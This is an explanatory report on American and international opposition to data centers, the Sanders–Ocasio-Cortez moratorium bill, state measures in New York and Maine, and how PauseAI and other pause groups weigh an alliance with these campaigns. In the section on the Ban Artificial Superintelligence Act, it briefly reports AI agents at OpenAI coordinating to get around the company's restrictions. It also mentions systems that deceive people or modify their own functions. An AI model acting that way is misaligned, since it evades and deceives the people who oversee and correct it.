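# Where Pause and Stop AI Groups Stand on Data Center Opposition

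## Data center opposition and the groups that want AI development halted

A data center is a building full of networked computers. The ones at issue here are mostly very large, and technology companies build them to create and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2025, large numbers of residents across the United States have organized to keep data centers out of their towns, and similar campaigns are under way on several other continents. A much smaller movement asks governments to halt the development of more capable AI, regardless of what happens to the data centers, because its members fear that people could lose control of such systems. Both movements face the same companies, and AI cannot advance without computers, so the smaller movement has had to decide whether to treat the larger one as an ally.

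### What residents object to and how they get their way

The complaints are mostly local and practical, and they vary from place to place. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, by Teirstein and Yoder, lists rising electricity bills, scarce water, noise, land use, tax breaks and distrust of technology companies and their owners. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Donald Trump won nearly 80% of the vote in 2024, rural conservatives are fighting a 40,000-acre project over its electricity use, its property tax breaks and its likely effect on the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Voters in Monterey Park, a left-leaning city in California, permanently banned data centers in June 2026 to protect their air and drinking water. Teirstein and Yoder also mention some residents' existential fears about AI, but as one motive among many, and opponents in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their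 Area* mostly gave environmental reasons.

Residents have leverage because a data center needs a physical site. Waging Nonviolence, a magazine about protest movements, points out that each one needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, and that elected officials have to approve or reject it. Zoning rules determine what kind of building may go on which land, so a developer who picks farmland must usually ask the council to rezone it. Neighbors can speak at the council meeting, and members who vote for an unpopular project risk losing their seats.

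Delay can be enough to end a data center project. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, describes how the development firm Natelli Investments withdrew its plan for a six-building, 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina. The firm cited changes to zoning ordinances that had delayed construction. Residents had also protested, petitioned and spoken at public meetings, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to the withdrawal. The effect of local opposition is similarly uncertain in many of the cancellations that trackers attribute to it.

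A moratorium goes further than a fight over one site. The town or county stops approving data centers for a fixed period, and its officials use the time to write rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, recommends the same at state level, so that regulators can study the risks before they decide. Many places now act before any developer has applied. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, gives several cases from that summer:

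- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, stopped new construction for 18 months while officials draft land-use and environmental standards.
- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota.
- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium because developers had approached its neighbors.
- Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that lasts through 2031 and cited its limited water supply. Nobody had proposed a specific project there.

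Five years is a long time for a temporary measure, and the line between a moratorium and a ban can get thin.

Higher levels of government can take away local power to block data centers. After objectors fought an Apple project in Athenry through the Irish courts and the company gave it up in 2018, Ireland's government passed legislation under which large applications bypass local councils, according to Waging Nonviolence. Ireland did get a pause around Dublin from 2021, but it came from the grid operator, which feared blackouts, and it lapsed in December 2025.

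### From one group's call to a national coalition

Towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia, North Carolina and elsewhere have passed temporary bans on data centers since August 2025, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Senator Sanders' office. In October 2025, Food & Water Watch, an American environmental organization, called for a nationwide halt. Its announcement, *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers*, describes the group as probably the first national organization to do so. Mitch Jones, who directs the group's policy and litigation work, recalled in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* that most people who heard the idea dismissed it without considering it.

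The campaign still gained support quickly. On December 8, 2025, Food & Water Watch published *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the press release for a joint letter to Congress that it had organized. In the letter, the groups ask for a halt until regulations can protect communities, families, the environment and health. They focus mostly on local and environmental harm, but they also warn of job losses and cite an AI executive's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The campaign's founding documents therefore included a complaint about AI itself, though it concerned employment rather than losing control of machines.

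In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. A second letter to Congress, signed by more than 520 organizations, followed on June 11. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Americans for Financial Reform among the signers.

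The Stop Data Centers Coalition started the same day. Its slogan is "No New Data Centers", and it offers local campaigns shared resources while it presses for the national halt. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) lists health, faith, environmental, labor and community organizations as members. By their own counts, one member, Citizens Action Coalition, has helped Indiana communities stop at least a dozen proposals, and another has worked with partners on at least 17 local moratoriums in North Carolina. In July 2026 New York became the first state to adopt a moratorium, which lasts one year (CBS News, *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*).

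Some opposition abroad predates the American wave. In 2021, Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data center outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. The town council approved it that December, but campaigners then won a series of victories, according to Waging Nonviolence: the national government imposed a moratorium on new very large sites, a party opposed to the project won the local elections, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and Meta gave up by July 2022. In Chile, Google went back to redesign a project in 2024 after a court ruling on the strain to Santiago's aquifer. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) reports that Indian citizen groups worried about water and power have protested in Mumbai and Visakhapatnam.

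### How large the opposition is

Gallup asked Americans in March 2026 whether they would favor an AI data center in their local area. Seventy-one percent were opposed and about a quarter were in favor. Forty-eight percent of all adults were strongly opposed. Fewer people, 53%, opposed a local nuclear power plant. According to Teirstein and Yoder, Gallup found that 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed a data center. The gap was wider for strong opposition, at 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans.

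Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens opposed new data centers in their area in June and July 2026, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Gallup's 71% also dates from March, so the level seems to depend a good deal on how pollsters ask the question. The 12-point rise is better evidence that opposition has grown, because both figures come from Annenberg.

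Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, is the usual source for the effect of opposition on construction. Its *Q1 2026* report counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026, roughly the same as in all of 2025. Rogelberg reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months.

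The second quarter was quieter. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion and 843 groups in 49 states, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The 45 projects still equaled more than half the number of large developments that the trackers began following that quarter. More than 500,000 people signed one petition against a project in Tennessee, far more than could live near it.

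*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) cites a count by the climate company Relae, which found that community opposition stopped 16 American projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion. Relae counts only cancellations, while Data Center Watch also includes delays, so the difference between Data Center Watch's 45 projects and Relae's 16 is not evidence of a decline. Delayed projects may still go ahead, and the dollar figures measure planned investment, not computers that companies have permanently lost.

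On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in all but one of 41 local ballot measures, 21 of them in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Communities that put the question on a ballot are probably more hostile to data centers than average, but a result that lopsided is rare in American politics.

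### The groups that want AI development halted

The idea of a pause reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to suspend their largest AI experiments. More than 30,000 people signed. Around the same time, Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, began gathering people online who wanted an international pause, and the group became PauseAI. The magazine Shaastra describes it as a grassroots movement with chapters in 15 countries, whose volunteers hold conferences on citizen lobbying, raise money and help start new local groups. Its chapters also hold public protests. Matilda da Rui, PauseAI's head of strategy, told the magazine that the organization does not oppose all AI and sees uses for it in medicine and science. PauseAI wants to prevent the development and deployment of highly capable general-purpose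 systems until people can control them safely.

PauseAI US is a separate organization from PauseAI, with its own leadership. It grew out of protests that Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, began organizing in 2023. Like PauseAI, it wants an international agreement to pause the most capable AI, which it pursues through lawful demonstrations, local volunteer groups and direct lobbying of Congress.

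StopAI is smaller and more confrontational. Activists in the San Francisco Bay Area formed it in 2024 to demand a permanent ban on AI that would match or exceed human abilities in all areas. Its members practice nonviolent civil disobedience, and police have arrested some of them for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

Policy-focused safety organizations work on the same dangers by briefing officials, drafting rules and lobbying, with little or no mass protest. They include the Future of Life Institute; the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a one-sentence warning about extinction that many leading researchers signed; and ControlAI, which briefs legislators in Britain and elsewhere. Public First Action, run by former congressman Brad Carson, spends money on elections in support of AI safeguards, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the AI company Anthropic has given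 it $20 million. These groups' methods are more alike than their demands. Some want a halt as much as PauseAI does, while others want testing and disclosure rules that would let development continue.

These groups are all far smaller than the data center movement, so an alliance is tempting to them but would leave them with little control over its direction.

### Why catastrophic risk is a different complaint

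When Food & Water Watch made its call in October 2025, its director, Wenonah Hauter, described the industry as "an existential threat for scores of communities", referring to water and power. People who worry about catastrophic risk use nearly the same words to mean the death or permanent disempowerment of all of humanity.

These groups argue that developers train a modern AI model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and cannot yet reliably check what aims it has picked up. In their view, this matters little with a weak system, since people can correct it or switch it off. But a system that was better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers might be able to stop them from doing either. Da Rui concludes, "Once control is lost, it may not be possible to regain it." According to Shaastra, critics dismiss this argument as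 paranoia that adds to the hype about AI.

A silent data center in a desert, with its own solar plant and no need for fresh water, would avoid almost every complaint about bills, noise and wells. It would leave the catastrophic risk unchanged, because that risk comes from the model, which could do harm far from the computers it runs on. For the same reason, a town can solve its own problem by sending the developer to the next county, but a pause that covered only one county, or perhaps only one country, would achieve little. The two sets of concerns do overlap somewhat. Da Rui also worries that people who lose their jobs to AI will lose political influence too, which is close to the concern about job losses in the December 2025 letter.

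The effect of blocking a data center also depends on what its computers would be used for. Training creates a model by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. Inference is the computing that runs the model each time somebody uses it. A pause is chiefly about training, particularly of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and inference both use power and water, so residents have no reason to care which one a building is for. TechSpot notes that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet are building for both, and much of the equipment can do either job. Blocking a data center might therefore hold back the next frontier model, or it might only leave less capacity for users of existing ones.

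### Four ways to respond

A pause or stop group can respond to the data center movement in four ways, which it can combine. *Endorsement* is a public statement of support, either for the opposition in general or for a particular measure such as a state moratorium. *Joint protest* means that the group helps to organize a march or rally with data center opponents, or takes part under its own name, so a member who attends privately does not commit the group. Joint protest does not require endorsement, since people can march together with different demands.

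*Explicit refusal* is a public statement that the group will not support data center campaigns or wants to keep its distance from them. *Silence* means that no public statement can be found. A silent group may be divided, busy or quietly sympathetic, but its silence is not evidence for any of these. In a federation such as PauseAI, positions can also differ by level. For example, a national chapter may attend a rally that the international organization has never mentioned.

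## What data center moratoriums and a pause would each halt

Groups endorse specific moratorium proposals, which differ in which buildings they cover, what would end the halt, and whether they restrict AI models at all. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's federal bill goes furthest of the data center measures. The state measures delay permits. PauseAI's proposal and a second Sanders bill, from September 2026, restrict AI systems.

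### What the Moratorium Act covers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is the text that Sanders introduced on March 25. It applies to any site, or group of connected sites under common control, that meets either of two tests:

- The operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". The bill sets no minimum size here and does not define "at scale".
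- It can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

The first test covers both training and inference. The second depends only on a building's equipment, so it could apply to a scientific supercomputer, but it also prevents a company from avoiding the Act by describing its AI chips as something else.

From the day the Act became law, nobody could start or continue "the construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centers. Work on half-built sites would have to stop. The bill does not define upgrading, but adding racks would surely count, and replacing old chips with faster ones probably would too, because the definition of a data center includes its equipment. Computers already in place could keep running, and their owners could train any model on them.

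The Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on each site's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and jobs, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check them. The reports would not have to cover which models a company trains there or how much computing it uses, the information an official enforcing a pause would most need. The bill also sets no fines or prison terms.

### What would end the federal halt

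The moratorium has no expiry date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met three sets of conditions, and one of those laws would have to explicitly end the moratorium.

1. The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
2. Workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
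3. New data centers do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

Read literally, these conditions are very demanding. Any data center that ran on natural gas would arguably fail the climate condition. But a later Congress could repeal the Act without meeting any of the conditions.

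The first condition comes closest to what pause groups want, but it concerns release. A company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. Congress could therefore satisfy every condition and lift the moratorium while frontier training continued.

The Act would also require the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of American chips, computers and networking equipment for use in AI data centers, or in large-scale AI training and deployment generally, in any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The ban would begin on enactment, when the United States would still lack such laws. It is hard to think of a country that has them all, so the ban would at first apply to nearly every country, including allies. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the ban as a way to stop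 a global race to eliminate jobs or to build an AI "that destroys the planet".

Catastrophic risk appears mainly in the bill's findings, the opening section where Congress gives its reasons. Sanders quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He also cites the 2023 open letter and a call by Hinton and fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The findings also include a forecast about white-collar jobs from Ford's chief executive and the size of a data center in Louisiana. Sanders' office announced the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but its binding clauses halt construction, upgrades and exports without forbidding anyone to develop a model.

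### The Act's status and its endorsers

Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. Her office's press release, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), summarizes the bill's conditions and uses "long-term economic and social stability" where the Senate text has "the future of humanity". The wording may differ only in the press release, because the bill tracker LegiScan lists the two bills as the same in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

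By August 2026, neither bill had moved beyond referral to committee. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, and the House bill, H.R. 9442, went to Energy and Commerce and to Foreign Affairs. On the day the legislation was announced, an Associated Press story published by WRTV, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), said it was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that members of both parties fear losing ground to China. Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat, has since called for a national moratorium. Both bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027.

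At least four organizations, none of them a pause or stop group, have backed the Act by name. Food & Water Watch urged members of Congress to "sponsor, champion and pass" it in *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket*. The American Association of University Professors formally endorsed it and said it was joining the national nurses' union in doing so. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, ran a petition supporting it.

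Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Letter* (2026), a June letter from more than 520 organizations, is weaker evidence because an organization could sign it and still object to parts of the Act. The letter calls for a national moratorium on all new data centers, including those for cryptocurrency, but doesn't name the Act or mention upgrades or exports. The signers' complaints about AI itself are job losses, social instability and economic concentration.

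PauseAI, PauseAI US and StopAI did not sign the letter, and the sponsors do not name them in either announcement of the Act. This does not show that they oppose the bill, since the organizers may never have approached anyone in the pause movement. Most signers are environmental, faith and neighborhood groups that already knew Food & Water Watch or its partners.

### The measures in New York and Maine

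Brookings counted at least 15 states that had considered a pause on data centers by July 2026. New York and Maine got furthest.

In June, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, a 12-month freeze on data center permits, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. A separate, broader bill introduced earlier would have stopped state and local permits of any kind until at least 90 days after state agencies had issued new rules, according to JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*.

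On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul then signed Executive Order 62, which DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes as narrower than the legislature's bill. The order pauses discretionary environmental permits from one state agency, the Department of Environmental Conservation, for any data center that can draw 50 megawatts or more. It exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, among other uses, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause applies to incomplete applications for both new buildings and expansions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, so developers who had already completed their applications could proceed.

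The 50-megawatt threshold comes from Hochul's order, and the 20-megawatt one comes from the federal Act. The pause under Hochul's order ends when another state department completes a review of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Foley & Lardner point out that the order sets no deadline, and the one-year length that news reports usually give is Hochul's estimate. The review does not cover the safety of AI models.

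Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* on December 2 that the legislature's bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it.

Maine almost became the first state to impose a data center moratorium. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have barred data center permits until November 2027. According to Brookings, the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a specific project with strong community support. The veto is therefore little evidence of how the governor would have treated a bill with that exemption.

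### PauseAI's proposed treaty

PauseAI's published proposal is for a treaty, signed by every member of the United Nations, that would control which AI systems anyone may train. It does not include a halt on data center construction. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) proposes an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval before training a model above a modest size, for example one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and again before deploying it.

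A stricter rule would apply to general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Developers could train one only if they could guarantee its safety. A system would fall under this rule if it met any one of three tests:

- It has more than 10¹² parameters.
- Its training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.
- Its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

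Companies passed that limit long ago. By February 2025 the organization had changed its opening demand to a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems", a description that is not tied to an aging model. Narrow systems, such as software that detects cancer in medical images, would stay legal.

PauseAI lists many ways to check compliance with the treaty. Inspectors could visit data centers, AI developers and chip factories, and governments could track chips, monitor electricity use, trace financial transactions and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI argues that this is feasible because very few companies make advanced AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, helped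 develop the idea. Pause advocates and data center opponents both target computing hardware, but the treaty would govern how people use it, while a moratorium governs whether they may install more.

PauseAI acknowledges that this control could weaken, because training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. One day a dangerous model might need only consumer hardware. PauseAI suggests that governments should then consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and the development of faster chips. Those measures would be drastic and much harder to enforce than a building permit.

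The pause would end once people knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that this may never happen, in which case the ban on training them would be permanent. It wants individual countries, especially the United States, to start now, but does not expect any of them to pause for long while competitors continue.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

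On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill much closer to PauseAI's proposal. They unveiled it on September 23. The reasons they gave had also changed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, including more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI that coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. It does not mention electricity, water or data centers.

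*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The ban would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause development of other "advanced AI" until a new federal department was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

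Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, developers would have to file plans with the department before starting work and get its approval before public deployment. This is a stronger check than the Moratorium Act's condition on releasing products, because officials would see a project before training began. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

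Like PauseAI, Sanders and Casar want international agreements, but they would not wait for one. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international deal.

In *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the libertarian magazine Reason objects that the ban would cover products people already use, because the sponsors themselves describe existing AI as having the forbidden traits. The OpenAI incident mentioned in Sanders' announcement supports this reading. People who want a pause may see this breadth as the purpose of the bill, but it would make the bill harder to pass.

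Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several current employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. He says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

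### Three projects under each measure

A hypothetical AI company in New York wants to build a 60-megawatt building to run existing models for users and a 500-megawatt campus to train future models. It also wants to do a training run much larger than its last one on computers it already owns. The table shows how each measure would affect these plans if it were in force where the company operates. The local moratorium represents the kind many towns and counties have adopted.

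| Measure | New inference building | New training campus | Larger run on existing computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium Act | Stops construction | Stops construction | Allows it, unless the company upgrades the site |
| New York's executive order | Holds up state permits | Holds up state permits | Allows it |
| New York's legislative bill | Freezes permits for 12 months | Freezes permits for 12 months | Allows it |
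| Maine's vetoed bill | Bars permits until November 2027 | Bars permits until November 2027 | Allows it |
| Local moratorium | Stops approval in that town or county | Stops approval in that town or county | Allows it |
| PauseAI's treaty | Allows construction; new models need approval before use | Allows construction, but not training above the limit | Forbids it above the limit unless the developer can guarantee safety |
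| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Allows construction, but bans superintelligent models | Allows construction, but not advanced AI development during the pause | Forbids it during the pause if the model counts as advanced |

The two kinds of measure differ most in the last column. Suppose the company owns 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ per second, so they reach PauseAI's 2024 limit of 10²⁵ operations in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. A six-month run would exceed the limit about sixty times over without any new construction, so no data center moratorium would prevent it. A construction halt would do little to limit the next training run, though it might limit the size of runs over several years.

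The inference building is the opposite case, because PauseAI's treaty would let the company build it and run approved models there. Its neighbors would hear the same fans and might pay the same higher bills as they would without the treaty. At 40 megawatts, the building would fall below the threshold in Hochul's order, but the Moratorium Act would still stop it.

The two measures have the most similar effect on the training campus. A moratorium prevents the company from building it, while a pause removes the main reason to build it. But a company that expected the pause to end might still build the campus, or use it for inference in the meantime.

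### Whether a moratorium can substitute for rules on AI

Critics of the Moratorium Act argue that a moratorium is the wrong remedy for the problems the bill cites. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar argues that a bill concerned with AI safety would focus on testing models, red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and transparency, and that higher utility bills would call for changes in how utilities divide costs. Omaar thinks Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez chose the moratorium first and then gathered enough fears to build support for it.

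This is partly unfair to the Act, because federal review of AI products is one of the conditions for ending the halt. But the Act leaves the design of that review to a future law. Until Congress passed that law, developers could release new models from existing data centers with no more federal scrutiny than before, so Omaar's point about the mismatch holds for as long as the moratorium would be in force.

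Brookings makes a milder version of the argument. It accepts that a moratorium can help a community by giving it time, but only if officials use that time to gather data, require transparency and negotiate with companies. It also doubts that slowing construction would reduce the demand for computing. On the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls moratoriums a tempting shortcut and argues that they would probably worsen the concentration of wealth they are supposed to prevent.

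Supporters answer that Congress needs the time. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) quotes Sanders saying that a halt would give the country a chance to work out how to make AI safe. His office similarly describes the Act as a way for democracy to catch up. The Act could also give Congress bargaining power over AI companies, which now lose nothing when it fails to regulate them. Under the Act, they could not expand in the United States until Congress passed safety, labor and environmental laws, so they would have a strong reason to help pass them.

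The weakness of the bargaining argument is that a Congress with enough votes to stop all AI construction could probably pass safety rules directly. State and local moratoriums avoid this problem because many are already in force, but they cannot win the same concessions. A county can demand quieter fans, a new water main or protection from higher bills in return for a permit. Neither the county nor the developer can set up a federal review of AI models.

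## PauseAI's international federation

PauseAI, the international federation, does not appear to have publicly endorsed or opposed a data center moratorium. In June 2026 its head of strategy, Matilda da Rui, and its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, published a long account of how PauseAI plans to grow, in which they clearly refuse to associate with general anti-AI feeling. They mention data center opponents in a single sentence, which is probably not part of that refusal, though it is easy to read it that way.

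### Voters whom politicians can count

*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (Da Rui and Fournes, 2026) argues that some politicians who accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic still do nothing about it, because acting is politically risky and hardly any voters are asking for it. At a conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, one member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group's stance but asked for more public support. A good briefing can persuade a legislator like her, but PauseAI wants to mobilize the voters who would make it safe for her to act.

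They borrow a test from the social movement scholar Charles Tilly, who thought politicians respond to a movement when it displays worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. An alliance with data center opponents would add numbers but could weaken unity, because PauseAI wants its supporters to name the same problem (catastrophic risk) and the same solution (a pause). If a legislator got a thousand letters about AI and half of them were about electricity bills, she could satisfy many of the writers with a new electricity tariff.

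Da Rui and Fournes also say that a pause is only a means of preventing catastrophe, and that PauseAI would back a better one if it came along. So their principles allow them to support a moratorium, but only if they believe that it would reduce the risk and that supporting it would not harm PauseAI more than it helped.

### Moyer's four roles

Da Rui and Fournes use a scheme from the American movement strategist Bill Moyer to explain where PauseAI fits among other groups. Moyer argued that a lasting movement needs people to fill four roles at the same time, and that it tends to stall if one role is empty or crowds out the others.

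- The *citizen* understands the problem and treats concern about it as normal. Da Rui and Fournes put science communicators here, along with experts such as Geoffrey Hinton.
- The *change agent* educates citizens, organizes them into local groups and coalitions, and wins over the majority with time.
- The *reformer* works inside institutions by briefing officials and drafting policy, as ControlAI does.
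- The *rebel* stands outside the mainstream and uses confrontation to make the public pay attention.

PauseAI calls itself a change agent because it trains volunteers and builds local groups, and it knows of no other organization doing this for a pause across several continents. Da Rui and Fournes expect most readers to see it as a rebel instead, because it holds protests. They say PauseAI marches to show how many people care and how serious they are, and that it tries to look mainstream when it does.

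Da Rui and Fournes assign the rebel's role to "entities building on general anti-AI sentiment", and they are wary of what they see as an inflammatory and occasionally violent strain among these groups. This is a little awkward, because Moyer holds that a movement needs its rebels, and they agree that the roles depend on one another. Their rule on alliances is narrower than their tone suggests. PauseAI will not ally with anyone it expects to foster violence or to use tactics that undermine its long-term aims. However, the second condition is vague enough that a cautious leader could use it to rule out almost any partner.

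In the same passage, Da Rui and Fournes write that parts of the industry are trying to portray "data centre NIMBY groups" ("not in my backyard") as saboteurs or foreign plants, and that a change agent who looked like a rebel would lose credibility in that climate. They are describing a smear and its likely effect on bystanders, and do not say that the smear is true or that PauseAI will refuse to work with the groups it targets.

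Most local campaigns fit the rebel's role poorly because they involve little defiance. A resident who speaks against a rezoning at a council meeting is using the ordinary process of local government. The role better fits the roughly 100 people who climbed into a Microsoft construction site in the Netherlands in November 2026 and hung banners, as Walker reported in *Protesters Break Into Microsoft Data Center Site To Campaign Against AI* (2026).

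### Four ways an alliance could go wrong

Da Rui and Fournes list the ways a mass movement for a pause could fail, with a warning sign and a safeguard for each. Four of these possible failures are relevant to data centers.

| Failure | Warning sign | Safeguard | Can PauseAI recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming to want a Western-only pause | Others quote PauseAI's materials to argue for racing China | Ask for a binding international treaty; build a presence in Asia | Yes |
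| Being read as Luddite | Journalists use the word, or supporters describe themselves as anti-technology | Keep to a positive demand; openly refuse association with general anti-AI feeling | Yes, but slowly |
| Capture or drift | Chapters depart from the core values, or outsiders join to redirect the group | A charter, a code of conduct, approved materials and a brand license that the global office can revoke | Yes |
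| Association with violence | A faction in or near PauseAI advocates or uses violence, or someone stages it to discredit the group | Strict nonviolence; publicly disown anyone who advocates violence | Only if it acts fast |

The worry about a Western-only pause is the most serious of these for moratoriums, because it concerns what the measures do and would apply even if every data center campaigner were an ideal ally. Da Rui and Fournes insist that PauseAI never asks for a unilateral pause, but each American moratorium binds only one country, state or town. If PauseAI endorsed the federal Moratorium Act, opponents could say that pause advocates want to stop American construction while China's continues. Da Rui and Fournes themselves mention reports that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for a network of data centers.

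PauseAI UK has already answered a version of this charge. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said that a pause would leave other nations to exploit the technology at Britain's expense. Joseph Miller, the chapter's director, replies in PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that no serious advocate wants Britain to shut down its AI industry alone. An organization that had endorsed a national halt on construction would find that reply harder to give. Joint protest carries less of this risk, since people can march together without agreeing to each other's demands.

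The federation's charter, dated March 26, says, "We are not anti-technology" (PauseAI, 2026). A halt on all large data centers could hold up the medical and scientific AI that PauseAI wants to keep, so supporting one would make it easier to believe that PauseAI is Luddite, or opposed to technology in general. But residents mostly complain about bills, water and land. A farmer can oppose a rezoning for those reasons without taking a position on whether AI should exist, and PauseAI could support her on the same grounds.

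Capture is already a concern inside PauseAI. In a comment under the June post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join the chapter care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. Recruiting data center opponents would presumably raise that share.

Another commenter relayed a harsher argument that when inexperienced organizers gather a lot of political will, more skilled political actors tend to take it over and use it for something else. The commenter's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator set up to restrain the railroads, which the railroads perhaps ended up using against their competitors. PauseAI answered that its demand is specific enough for supporters to notice if somebody changes it, and that a structured federation is harder to steer than a crowd. Both points are reasonable, but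 PauseAI would give up these protections if it became a junior member of a coalition whose main demand was somebody else's.

PauseAI used to be less guarded about alliances. *Growth Strategy*, an older page on its website, tells volunteers to build them and to learn from other movements. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic complained that many in the organization wanted a coalition of everyone who opposed work on AI, including neo-Luddites.

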